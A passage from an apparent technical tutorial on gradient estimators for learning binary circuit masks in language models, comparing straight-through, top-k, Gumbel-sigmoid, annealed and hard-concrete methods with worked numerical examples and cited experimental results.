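| 1 | 0.175 | 0.175 | both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.001 | both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | −0.024 | −0.024 | neither | −8.30 | −0.32 |
| 10 | 2.050 | 0.056 | both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 2.030 | 0.006 | both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 13 | 2.020 | −0.019 | strong only | −0.30 | 0.08 |
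| 14 | 2.051 | −0.039 | strong only | −0.30 | 0.08 |

At the start both heads are on and the error is zero, so only the penalty contributes to the gradient. Both scores start at 0.2, where the slope $m(1-m)$ is 0.2475, so the first update lowers each score by 0.1 × 0.2475 = 0.0248. The strong head matters twenty times as much as the weak one, but the gradient does not reflect this yet. On the ninth update both scores cross zero and both heads switch off.

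Without the estimator, the penalty would keep lowering both scores and the circuit would stay empty. With the estimator, the missing 2.1 produces a large gradient. The strong head's bracket is −2 × 2.0 × 2.1 + 0.1 = −8.3 and the weak head's is −2 × 0.1 × 2.1 + 0.1 = −0.32. The slope is almost exactly 0.25, so the strong head's score rises by 2.07 and the weak head's by 0.08, which is enough to switch both back on.

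The weak head should not have switched back on. Its bracket was negative only because the strong head was also off, leaving the circuit 2.1 short. With a gap that large, even an extra 0.1 reduces the squared error by more than the penalty adds. But the weak head's score is now barely above zero, and three updates later it switches off while the strong head stays on. The circuit is then only 0.1 short, so the weak head's bracket is −2 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.08 and its score keeps falling. The strong head's bracket is −0.3, so its score rises. The weak head stays off as long as the strong head stays on.

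But the strong head's score never converges. The gradient keeps pushing it up because raising the mask to 1.05 would close the remaining gap, even though a binary mask cannot exceed 1.

Real searches can also start without a useful gradient. If every unit is on, the masked model is identical to the full model, so the KL divergence between them has a gradient of zero. If the only objective is to match the full model, the gradient provides no information about the units until some of them switch off.

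### Keeping or dropping the sigmoid's slope

Bengio and colleagues preferred a version of the estimator without the factor $m(1-m)$. It treats the threshold as if it were the identity function and copies the gradient on the mask straight to the score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat m_i}$$

They tried both versions on their gated digit classifier and got better results without the factor. Part of the benefit may have come from larger steps. Their gates were on about a tenth of the time, and at a soft mask of 0.1 the factor is 0.09, so dropping it makes each step about eleven times larger at the same learning rate.

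Researchers use "straight-through" for both versions, so you can't tell from the name which one a paper used. The description can also be misleading. Yu and colleagues write that SafeSeek sets the slope of the binary mask to 1, but they mean its slope with respect to the soft mask, so the gradient is still multiplied by the sigmoid's slope.

The factor has a clear origin if the masks are random. Suppose a unit is on with probability $m = \sigma(s)$, and let $L_1$ and $L_0$ be the expected loss with the unit on and off. Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi (2025), in *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*, write out the exact gradient of the expected loss for random binary neurons. For a mask it becomes:

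$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\big[L_1 - L_0\big] \cdot m(1 - m)$$

Raising a unit's score raises the probability that the unit is on, at a rate of $m(1-m)$. The estimator keeps this factor but replaces the difference $L_1 - L_0$, which would take extra runs of the network to measure, with the slope from backpropagation. When a fixed threshold decides the mask, the score doesn't set a probability, and the factor only affects how far each score moves.

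There is also an argument for leaving out the inner derivative, $\sigma'(s)$. *AdaSTE* (2021), a paper on networks with binary weights, points out that the optimisation method mirror descent omits it by design, computing the slope of the loss with respect to the soft value $\sigma(s)$ and applying that slope directly to $s$. This only partly justifies omitting it for circuit masks, because mirror descent evaluates the loss at the soft value, while the straight-through estimator evaluates it at 0 or 1.

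How much the choice matters depends mostly on the optimiser. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, studied weights that a network rounds to a few allowed values, which is close to the situation of a mask. They proved that with plain gradient descent and small steps, changing the backward slope is nearly equivalent to changing the starting values and the learning rate. For a binary threshold at zero, only the starting values need to change. Applied to the sigmoid, their formula says that a run that keeps the factor and starts at score $s$ behaves like a run without it that starts at:

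$$M(s) = 2s + e^{s} - e^{-s}$$

For the two heads, $M(0.2)$ is 0.80. A penalty of 0.1 per update adds up to more than that on the ninth update, as in the table. $M(5)$ is about 158, so two heads that started at 5.0 would need about 1,600 updates to reach the threshold with the factor, and about 50 without it.

The optimiser Adam divides each step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so a factor that changes slowly cancels out. Schoenbauer and colleagues proved that under Adam the two versions follow nearly the same path from the same starting point, again for small steps. Their proofs also assume that the slope stays above some positive minimum, but the sigmoid's slope approaches zero at extreme scores.

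In their experiments, they trained ResNet50, an image classifier, under Adam with a slope of 1 and again with a more elaborate slope. Validation accuracy differed by 0.6 points, and 72% of the rounded weights ended at the same value. Two runs that differed only by 1% in learning rate agreed on 76%. These results are reassuring for someone who wants an accurate network, but less so for circuit search, where the mask settings are the result and two runs that perform equally well may select different units.

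An easy mistake is to drop the factor from the network's part of the gradient but still penalise the sum of the soft masks $m_i$. The penalty's gradient then keeps its factor of at most 0.25, which makes the penalty at least four times weaker relative to the rest of the loss. In the example, the penalty's gradient for a head at the threshold would be 0.025 instead of 0.1, and a head whose mask gradient was −0.05 would switch back on when it should stay off. Penalising $\hat m_i$ instead of $m_i$ avoids this, because both parts of the loss then go through the same estimator.

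### Four versions in circuit search

*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) gives the general recipe, which is to make any discrete choice on the forward pass and use the slope of any smooth function $F$ of the scores on the backward pass:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} \cdot \frac{\partial F(s)}{\partial s}$$

Circuit searches differ in how they make the discrete choice and in the $F$ they use.

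**Fixed threshold.** SafeSeek uses the formula from the start of this section with an adjustable threshold $\eta$, for which the paper suggests 0.5:

$$b_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sigma(s_i) > \eta$$

Each unit's mask depends only on its own score, so the circuit can grow or shrink freely during training, and the penalty has to control its size. Changing $\eta$ changes the score at which a unit switches. At $\eta = 0.9$, a unit needs a score above 2.2 to stay on, and the slope there is 0.09 instead of 0.25. A high threshold therefore also slows updates to the scores of units closest to switching.

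**Top-k.** Zou and colleagues replace the threshold with a ranking:

$$b_i = 1 \ \text{ if } m_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}, \qquad \hat m_i = m_i + \mathrm{sg}(b_i - m_i)$$

The circuit has exactly $k$ units at every step, so training needs no size penalty. The forward pass depends only on the order of the scores, so a unit can switch off when another unit's score rises above its own, even if its own score hasn't changed. Units outside the top $k$ still receive gradients and can re-enter it.

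With $k = 1$, the two heads of the example can never both be off. If the weak head ranks first, the circuit is 2.0 short and the gradient on the strong head's mask is −8. One update raises the strong head's score to 2.18 and the weak head's to 0.30, so the strong head replaces it. Equal starting scores would leave the first choice to the software's tie-breaking rule. Zou and colleagues start from tiny random scores instead.

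**Gumbel-sigmoid sampling.** DiscoGP adds random noise to each score before the threshold. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, draw two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 for each mask and compute:

$$\tilde m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{\tau}\right), \qquad b_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \tilde m_i > 0.5$$

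The network receives $\tilde m_i + \mathrm{sg}(b_i - \tilde m_i)$, so it still runs on zeros and ones, but the same scores can give a different circuit at each draw. The noise follows a logistic distribution, which makes the probability that a unit is on exactly $\sigma(s_i)$. In the two-head example, each head would be off on 45% of steps from the beginning, so the search would not need nine uninformed updates before the strong head's effect became visible. The noise can switch off any unit, however high its score. At a score of 5, this happens about once in 150 steps.

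The temperature $\tau$ changes only the slope on the backward pass, which is $\tilde m_i(1 - \tilde m_i)/\tau$. It has no effect on how often a unit is on, because dividing by a positive number does not change a sign.

DiscoGP's size penalty omits the noise and averages $\sigma(s_i)$ over the masks, separately for weights and for connections. Because $\sigma(s_i)$ is the probability that a unit is on, this average is the expected share of units kept. In the fixed-threshold version, the average doesn't give the share kept, because a unit with a soft mask of 0.55 is fully on but counts as only 0.55 in the average.

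DiscoGP also uses each mask twice. The reversed mask, $1 - \hat m_i$, is binary too, and running the model with it shows what the network can do without the circuit. The loss pushes the model's answers in this run towards a uniform guess. Switching on a unit that helps with the task can then lower the loss both by improving the circuit and by making the rest of the network worse at the task.

**A step with a sigmoid-shaped slope.** OpenAI's pruning method, from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, has no soft mask in the forward pass at all. The mask is a step function of the score, and the code supplies a slope for it on the backward pass:

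$$b_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ s_i > 0, \qquad \frac{\partial b_i}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{1}{T}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i}{T}\right)\left(1 - \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i}{T}\right)\right)$$

At temperature $T = 1$, this estimator is the same as the stop-gradient formula. A lower temperature concentrates the gradient on units near the threshold. The size penalty is the number of units that are on, rather than a sum of soft masks. This changes the loss but not the gradients, because backpropagation uses the same substitute slope for the count.

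More importantly, the method clamps every score to the range from −1 to 1 after each step. At $T = 1$ the slope within that range varies only between 0.197 and 0.25, so it behaves almost like the version without the sigmoid factor, apart from a constant. The clamp also keeps every score close enough to the threshold to cross it in relatively few updates. With the penalty and learning rate of the two-head example, a head at the upper limit could switch off after about 44 updates, compared with 1,600 from a score of 5.0. However, the clamp makes the scores less informative about which units matter most, since many can end up at the limit.

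OpenAI's researchers set a target loss for the task, then find the number of units that exactly meets it by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. They use this number as the size of the final circuit instead of the number of units that training left on, and report that the two sometimes differ substantially.

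## Why the substitute gradient picks useful parts, and where it misleads

The slope of the loss with respect to a unit's mask is the search's only information about the unit's usefulness, because the sigmoid's factor, $m_i(1-m_i)$, depends only on the score. But the slope describes the effect of a tiny change in the mask, and a binary mask can only switch between 0 and 1.

### The slope and the flip

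What the search needs to know about each unit is how much the loss changes when the unit switches on and the others stay as they are:

$$\Delta_i = L(b_i = 1) - L(b_i = 0)$$

A negative value means the unit helps. Gradient approximation uses the slope $g_i = \partial L / \partial \hat m_i$ at the current binary mask instead of measuring $\Delta_i$ directly.

A Taylor expansion shows how far apart the two can be. Let $c_i$ be the loss's second derivative with respect to the mask, which measures how much the loss curves. Then:

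$$\Delta_i = g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i + \dots \ \text{ if the unit is off}, \qquad \Delta_i = g_i - \tfrac{1}{2}c_i + \dots \ \text{ if it is on}$$

If the loss is linear in the mask, $c_i$ and all the later terms are zero, and the slope equals the flip exactly.

The squared error in the earlier two-head example, where the heads add 2.0 and 0.1 towards a target of 2.1, is not linear. Without the size penalty, the numbers are:

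| Heads on now | Strong head: slope | Strong head: true change | Weak head: slope | Weak head: true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −8.40 | −4.40 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| Strong only | −0.40 | −4.40 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Both | 0 | −4.00 | 0 | −0.01 |

When both heads are off, the slope overestimates the strong head's value but still ranks it far above the weak one, and this ranking is why the search works. When the strong head is on, its slope is almost zero, because the error is already small and strengthening the head slightly would reduce it very little. Switching the head off would still increase the error greatly, so a small slope on a unit that is on is poor evidence that the circuit can do without it.

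The slope can also have the wrong sign. Bengio and colleagues called the estimator clearly biased, but wrote that it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, with no guarantee for deeper networks. They gave no proof, and the sign can be wrong even for a single layer if the loss is curved enough. Suppose the circuit's output is 1 below its target and turning on a head would add 4. The slope is −8, so the update pushes toward turning the head on, which would raise the squared error from 1 to 9. With squared error, the sign is wrong whenever a head adds more than twice the shortfall.

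### The link to attribution patching

Differentiating the mixture of a unit's output $z_i$ and its replacement $r_i$ with respect to the mask gives:

$$g_i = (z_i - r_i) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde z_i}$$

When masked units are replaced with zero, the substitute gradient is the unit's output $z_i$ times the loss gradient at that output. If the unit is off, $z_i$ is the output it would have contributed. For an attention head, the product is a dot product. The gradient vector points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so if the head's output points the other way, the product is negative and the update raises the head's score.

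Circuit researchers already used this quantity, which they call an attribution patching score. In activation patching, they replace a unit's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and measure how the model's output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change for all units in one backward pass, as the gradient times the difference between the two activations. A mask search in effect computes this score for every unit at every step. The main difference is that attribution patching usually scores the units once, with the rest of the model intact, while the mask search scores them again each time the circuit changes.

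So attribution patching's accuracy indicates how rough the slopes are. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates for individual connections with the true effects and found a weak correlation, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which the paper interprets as the estimates being about twice as large as the true effects. But noise could produce that slope even if the estimates aren't inflated. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, and the slope of an ordinary least-squares fit equals the correlation when both sets of numbers have the same spread. The estimates were still good enough for attribution patching to beat ACDC at recovering known circuits.

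*AtP* (2024) traces one kind of error to attention. A head uses the softmax function to turn raw scores into attention weights that sum to 1. If one of two tokens has a raw score 7 higher than the other, it gets 99.9% of the attention, and the slope of its weight with respect to the score difference is only 0.0009. If an intervention changes the difference to −7, extrapolating from the slope gives a fall in the weight of about 0.013, but the actual fall is 0.998. The paper found many important queries and keys (the vectors that set the raw scores) that attribution patching had missed for this reason. It corrects the error by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

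A mask on a head's output comes after that head's own softmax, so it avoids the problem there. But some heads work by changing where later heads attend, and the gradients for their masks pass through the later heads' softmax. How much this matters depends on the behaviour. When *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) swapped in whole activation vectors from another prompt, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect, which means little of the effect passed through the softmax.

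Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the part of the network after the unit. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates using the unit's own curvature made them worse, with errors above 750%.

They propose a reliability score, which divides the curvature term by the slope:

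$$\tilde R_i = \frac{|c_i|}{2\,|g_i|}$$

The slope is trustworthy when the score is near zero, but the error may be as large as the estimate when the score is near 1. In the example, the score is 0.02 for the weak head and 0.48 for the strong one when both heads are off. When both are on, the slopes are zero and the score is infinite.

Adding the curvature term to the estimate removes the leading error. A version that splits the change into five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Each unit needs its own extra backward pass, so this is better suited to checking a few doubtful heads than to a training loop. It also corrects for only one flip at a time, while a mask search often flips several units in one update. In the example, switching on the strong head alone lowers the loss by 4.40 and the weak head alone by 0.41, but switching on both lowers it by 4.41, not by their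 sum of 4.81.

### The same circuits can have different slopes

The true change $\Delta_i$ depends only on the loss at binary masks, but the slope also depends on how the code handles values in between, even though the network never runs on them. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about estimators of this kind in general, noting that two functions can agree at every discrete choice and still have different gradients there.

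In circuit search, the position of the mask can make this difference. GPT-2's neurons use an activation function called GELU, which maps 0 to 0 and large negative inputs to nearly 0. Take a neuron whose input is −3, so its output is about −0.004. If the mask multiplies the output, the mask's slope is −0.004 times the gradient, which is correct. Multiplying the input instead gives the same network whenever the mask is exactly 0 or 1, but it changes the slope. GELU has a slope of 0.5 at zero, so when the neuron is off, the mask's slope is −1.5 times the gradient. A neuron that does almost nothing then gets an update about 370 times too large. Masking after the activation function avoids this.

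An extreme case is multiplying a unit's output by $\hat m_i^2$ instead of $\hat m_i$. This would not change how any circuit behaves, but every unit that was off would have a slope of zero and could not be turned back on.

### What the estimator gives on average

If the search draws its masks at random, with each unit on with probability $m$, the exact gradient is $m(1-m)$ times the average flip. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, proved what the straight-through estimator gives on average instead. For a single unit, write $g(0)$ and $g(1)$ for the slopes when it is off and on:

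$$\mathbb{E}[\text{estimate}] = m(1-m)\,\big[(1-m)\,g(0) + m\,g(1)\big]$$

The theorem holds for any differentiable loss, so it applies to a language model with learnable masks. It does not cover the Gumbel-sigmoid, whose slope in the backward pass varies with the random noise.

For the strong head with the weak head off, the slopes are −8.4 and −0.4 and the true change is −4.4. The formula's bracket is −7.6 if the head is on 10% of the time, exactly −4.4 at 50%, and −1.2 at 90%. With this loss, the estimator quickly turns on a useful head that is mostly off, but only weakly counteracts the size penalty once the head is mostly on.

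Liu and colleagues' estimator, ReinMax, weights the two slopes equally, which is exact for any quadratic loss and takes almost no extra computation. To get equal weights from one random draw, it has to magnify rare outcomes. For a unit that is on 1% of the time, a draw with the unit on counts 50 times as much as under the plain estimator. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) reports that this makes the variance much higher.

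Less biased estimators have not reliably given better results. Gourevitch and colleagues used several estimators to steer generative models towards a goal. The plain straight-through estimator did substantially worse than the best alternatives on Sudoku puzzles, but it was among the best at generating images to match a caption, where it clearly beat ReinMax.

### Two heads that can each do the job

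Redundancy causes a worse failure than a slope of the wrong size. Suppose two heads can each produce a behaviour alone, and the output cannot rise above 1:

$$\text{output} = \min\big(1,\ 1.5\,(m_1 + m_2)\big), \qquad L = -\,\text{output} + 0.1\,(m_1 + m_2)$$

The best circuit keeps one head. The sum is 1.5 with one head on and 3 with both on, and the cap holds the output at 1 in either case, so weakening a head slightly has no effect and both slopes are zero. A zero slope is right when both heads are on, since removing one doesn't change the output, but wrong when only one is on, since removing it drops the output from 1 to 0. With both slopes at zero, only the penalty moves the scores, and it lowers them until both heads are off.

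The table shows a search that starts from scores of 0.2 and 0.3, with a fixed threshold and a learning rate of 1. The last column leaves out the penalty.

| Updates so far | Head 1's score | Head 2's score | Heads on | Output | Slope for each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | both | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.024 | 0.077 | head 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | −0.124 | −0.022 | neither | 0 | −1.5 |
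| 14 | 0.225 | 0.328 | both | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | −0.024 | 0.081 | head 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| 28 | −0.124 | −0.019 | neither | 0 | −1.5 |

A gradient appears only when both heads are off, and it is the same for both, so they turn back on at the same time. Of the 15 updates in the second cycle, ten have both heads on, four have the best circuit and one has both heads off. The search reaches the best circuit in every cycle but doesn't stay there, because no gradient keeps it there.

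Drawing the masks at random stops the cycling but doesn't find the right circuit. The slope is nonzero only on draws where both heads are off, so the average bracket is $-1.5(1-m_1)(1-m_2) + 0.1$ for either head. Both soft masks climb to roughly 0.74 and stop, so the final threshold keeps both heads. The exact gradient would separate them. Its bracket for head 1 is $-(1-m_2) + 0.1$, which turns positive once head 2 is on more than 90% of the time, and head 1 then switches off. Averaging the slopes at 0 and 1, as ReinMax does, gives $-0.75(1-m_2) + 0.1$, which separates the heads once head 2 is on more than 87% of the time. A top-k mask with $k = 1$ also avoids the problem, because one head is always on and no penalty pushes it off.

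Real models have similar but less tidy redundancy, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-task circuit. While the main heads are working, a backup head contributes little towards the answer and its slope is small, so the penalty can remove it early. If the search later switches off a main head, the backup head's contribution and slope both grow. Attribution patching on the intact model would miss this change, but a mask search can detect it because it recomputes the slopes. The search may then restore the backup head instead of the main one, producing a circuit that does the task with heads the full model barely relies on. This is a prediction from the formula, not a measured result.

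Heads that work only in sequence cause the opposite problem. If the output is $m_1 m_2$, each head's slope is minus the other head's mask. When both heads are on, both slopes are −1, so the search keeps them. When both are off, both slopes are zero. This is accurate, because turning on either head alone doesn't change the output, but the gradient then cannot turn the pair back on. That is a good reason to start a search with every unit on.

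### What the convergence theorems cover

Several theorems give conditions under which straight-through training reaches the right solution despite following inaccurate gradients. They all concern small quantised networks, whose weights or activations take only a few allowed values, rather than masks on a frozen language model.

Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, studied a two-layer network whose hidden neurons output 0 or 1, assuming Gaussian inputs, unlimited data, and labels from another network of the same shape. They compared three slopes for the backward pass: the slope of the identity, which is 1 everywhere; the slope of a ReLU, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise; and the slope of a clipped ReLU, which is 1 only between 0 and 1. With either ReLU slope and a small enough learning rate,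 the loss falls at every step and training converges to a minimum or a saddle point. With the identity slope, the substitute gradient is not zero at some local minima, so training cannot settle there.

The identity's gradient never points against the true one in this setting, so a roughly correct direction isn't enough for convergence. The theorem is only a weak objection to using the identity, because the minima it describes are poor solutions anyway. The experiments are more worrying. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a 20-layer network with 4-bit activations reached 91.2% accuracy with the clipped slope, 86.6% with the ReLU slope and 54.2% with the identity. When Yin and colleagues started from the two better solutions and continued with the identity, training moved away from them, even at a tiny learning rate. On handwritten digits, with a shallower network, all three slopes gave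 over 98% accuracy.

*Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) removed the strong assumption of unlimited data for a two-layer network with binary weights and binary activations. It still assumed Gaussian inputs and labels generated by a correct set of binary weights. For $n$-dimensional inputs, on the order of $n^2$ examples are enough for the average of the weights over training to approach the correct weights, and rounding that average recovers them exactly. With on the order of $n^4$ examples, the binary weights themselves repeatedly reach the correct values.

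If the labels are noisy, though, training also repeatedly leaves the correct weights, with a probability of at least about one half. The noise leaves some error even at the correct weights, so the gradient isn't zero, and the underlying real-valued weights keep drifting in the same direction until one changes sign. The resulting error pushes it back, and the cycle repeats. Masks that keep switching on and off late in a circuit search may do so for a similar reason.

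Averaging works in Jeong and colleagues' setting because each weight spends much longer at the correct value than at the wrong one. It would not help with the two redundant heads, because head 1 is on for ten updates in fifteen and head 2 for fourteen, so rounding their averages keeps both. The theorem also relies on there being a single correct answer that training returns to, whereas a model can have several circuits for the same task. The guarantee is also sensitive to the data. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, training failed on some non-Gaussian inputs until they normalised them.

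*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) shows that the substitute gradient can be an exact subgradient (a slope that remains defined at corners) of a different, convex loss. The proof covers the identity slope in a two-layer network with binary activations, a fixed and sufficiently wide output layer, first-layer weights that start at zero, and a hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the right side by a set margin. It does not assume that the inputs are Gaussian or that a correct network generated the labels. Because the different loss is convex, training behaves like a well-understood method. Ying uses this to bound how much the trained weights change on average when one training example changes, and how much worse the network does on new data than on its training data.

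The tradeoff is that all the hidden neurons' weights remain multiples of a single vector, so the network is only a linear classifier. The bound also does not guarantee that similar training sets lead to the same decisions. Ying constructs two training sets that differ in one example and lead to opposite answers on a test point. That kind of stability would be too weak for a circuit search.

In a circuit search, the gradient passes through the frozen model using its true derivatives. The search uses the substitute slope only once for each unit, at the last step from the mask to the score. This helps limit the errors that can build up in a network with binary activations, where the gradient for an early layer passes through the substitute slope of every later layer. Bengio and colleagues warned about depth because of this buildup, and it may be why the choice of slope mattered so much in Yin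 and colleagues' 20-layer network.

Schoenbauer and colleagues proved that different backward slopes train in nearly the same way, and concluded that researchers should stop worrying about how closely the slope imitates the step. In circuit search, however, changing the backward slope doesn't help when the loss has a slope of zero with respect to the mask, as it does when one of two redundant heads is on. The score's gradient is the product of these two slopes, so it is still zero.

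## Keeping the trained mask and the final circuit the same

A search that trains soft masks and applies the threshold only at the end needs no substitute gradient. But during training the network runs with its units turned down to strengths such as 0.3 or 0.6, while the reported circuit has every unit fully on or off. The two networks can therefore behave differently. This difference is called the training-inference gap, or often the discretization gap in papers on pruning.

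### A solution that exists only at half strength

Suppose one unit adds 4 to a model's output and another subtracts 2, so the full model's output is 2. The search tries to match that output with as few units as possible:

$$L = (2 - 4m_1 + 2m_2)^2 + 0.1\,(m_1 + m_2)$$

| Mask on the +4 unit | Mask on the −2 unit | Output | Squared error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 |
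| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.10 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 16 | 16.10 |

Soft masks of 0.5 and 0 reproduce the output exactly. They sum to 0.5, whereas the correct circuit keeps both units on and has a mask sum of 2, so a soft search settles on the half-strength solution. Thresholding then turns the +4 unit fully on or fully off, which makes the output 4 or 0. The penalty pulls the soft mask slightly below one half, to 0.497, so the usual threshold leaves an empty circuit. The training loss is about 0.05, but the exported circuit has a loss of 4.

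Li and Janson say they don't train soft masks directly because the masks tend to settle at whatever values minimize the loss, with no pressure to reach 0 or 1.

With a straight-through estimator, the network always runs with masks of 0 and 1, so the logged squared error is always that of a real circuit. For example, with the same loss, a learning rate of 1 and starting scores of 0.2, the penalty switches both units off on the ninth update, and the resulting error brings both back by the twelfth. After 17 updates the penalty has switched the −2 unit off again, and the next update restores it. Someone who stopped the run between those two updates would export the wrong circuit, but the log would show its error of 4.

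Training with binary masks therefore makes the measured loss reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the search finds the best circuit. In the earlier example, where either of two heads could perform the task alone, every measured loss was that of a real circuit, but the search didn't stay at the best one.

### Sharpening the sigmoid during training

One alternative is to start with soft masks and make them steadily harder. The search divides each score by a temperature $T$ and lowers the temperature as training goes on:

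$$m_i = \sigma(s_i / T), \qquad \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{m_i(1 - m_i)}{T}$$

A score of 0.1 gives a soft mask of 0.525 at a temperature of 1, 0.731 at 0.1 and 0.99995 at 0.01. Continuous sparsification lowers the temperature during training, so the soft masks are almost binary by the end and rounding them changes very little.

Annealing causes vanishing gradients. At a temperature of 0.01, the slope is 25 for a unit whose score is zero, 0.0045 for a score of 0.1, and about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ for a score of 0.5. Late in training, only units very close to the threshold can still change. *S2HPruner* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on pruning image classifiers, names this as the main drawback of annealing.

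Lowering the temperature also doesn't remove the half-strength solution straight away. The +4 unit's mask can stay near 0.5 as long as its score shrinks along with the temperature. The mask leaves that value only when the sigmoid becomes so steep that an update overshoots, which happens below a temperature of about 0.1 with plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01. Whether the mask then moves toward 0 or 1 may depend more on the step size and the cooling schedule than on which circuit is better.

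Annealing has worked well in practice, at least on one large model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applied continuous sparsification to sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 9B. It compared the learned masks with integrated gradients, which scores each feature separately by averaging gradients between its actual value and its replacement. On every task, the learned masks gave more faithful circuits for their size, and one circuit recovered 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features. Ten runs with different penalty weights gave circuits of different sizes, and the smaller ones were nearly always subsets of the larger ones. We would expect less overlap if annealing had kept or dropped many features by chance.

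### Hard concrete masks

The hard concrete distribution makes masks random, so that a unit cannot sit quietly at half strength. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each mask and compute:

$$\tilde m_i = \sigma\!\left(s_i + \tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right), \qquad m_i = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,\tilde m_i - 0.1)\big)$$

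The second formula stretches the range from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1) and then clips it, so values below 0 become exactly 0 and values above 1 become exactly 1. Between those limits the mask is a smooth function of the score, so backpropagation needs no substitute slope. The size penalty usually depends on the probability that a mask is not zero, which is also a smooth function of the score.

In the two-unit example, a +4 unit with a score of 0 still has an average mask of 0.5, but noise makes the mask vary from draw to draw. With the −2 unit off, a steady mask of 0.5 had an error of 0, while the noisy mask has an average squared error of 16 times its variance, or about 1.2. If both units have high scores, their masks are nearly always 1 and the error stays close to 0.

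When a sampled mask value is clipped to exactly 0 or 1, the unit's score gets no gradient from the network, because the clipping function is flat there. The score gets gradient from the network only when the unit is partly on, and many other units are usually partly on too.

Steven Cao and colleagues used this distribution in subnetwork probing (2021), as did De Cao and colleagues. Edge Pruning replaces the activation on a switched-off connection with one from a contrasting prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues also give each unit its own mask and multiply it into the masks of its outgoing connections. With connection masks alone, the search had trouble removing enough connections, whereas a single unit mask can remove many at once.

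Some masks can still be between 0 and 1 when training ends, so the search has to round them to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues average all the masks, treat the average as the share of connections to keep, and look for the threshold that keeps that share. For example, masks of 1.0, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 average 0.5, so two of the four connections stay, and the threshold has to lie between 0.35 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept only one. In their runs the threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

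Even after rounding, Edge Pruning's circuit was more faithful to the full model than those found by ACDC and attribution patching. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on a version of the name task with many sentence templates, using 200 training examples and removing 96.6% of connections. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for attribution patching. ACDC took nearly seven times as long as Edge Pruning, while attribution patching took only 21 seconds.

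The method also scales to larger models, but it takes a lot of compute. In CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, Edge Pruning kept 1,041 of 3.87 million connections for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". The circuit was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson doubt the usual explanation for why hard concrete works, which credits its size penalty. They argue that what helps is measuring gradients at random strengths, because the average of those gradients is close to the effect of switching a unit fully on or off. For a single unit this follows from basic calculus:

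$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}\, dm_i = L(m_i = 1) - L(m_i = 0)$$

In the example, suppose the +4 unit is on. Without the penalty, the slope of the squared error with respect to the −2 unit's mask rises from −8 when that unit is off to 0 when it is fully on. The average slope is −4, exactly the change in squared error from switching the unit on. A straight-through estimator would use −8 if the unit is currently off and 0 if it is on.

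The paper's own method, uniform gradient sampling, builds on this identity. Let $p = \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the mask's score. On each draw, the mask takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1 with probability $p(1-p)$. Otherwise it is exactly 0 or 1, with probabilities chosen so that its mean is $p$. The network's gradient updates the score only on draws where the mask falls strictly between 0 and 1.

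The identity is exact when only one unit at a time is partly on. Training thousands of masks that way would be far too slow, so the method lets several units be partly on at once, which introduces some bias. The bias should shrink as the scores move away from zero, because units are then rarely drawn as partly on. The table compares this method with Edge Pruning's version of hard concrete.

| Selection score | Partly on, hard concrete | Partly on, uniform sampling |
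|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 25% |
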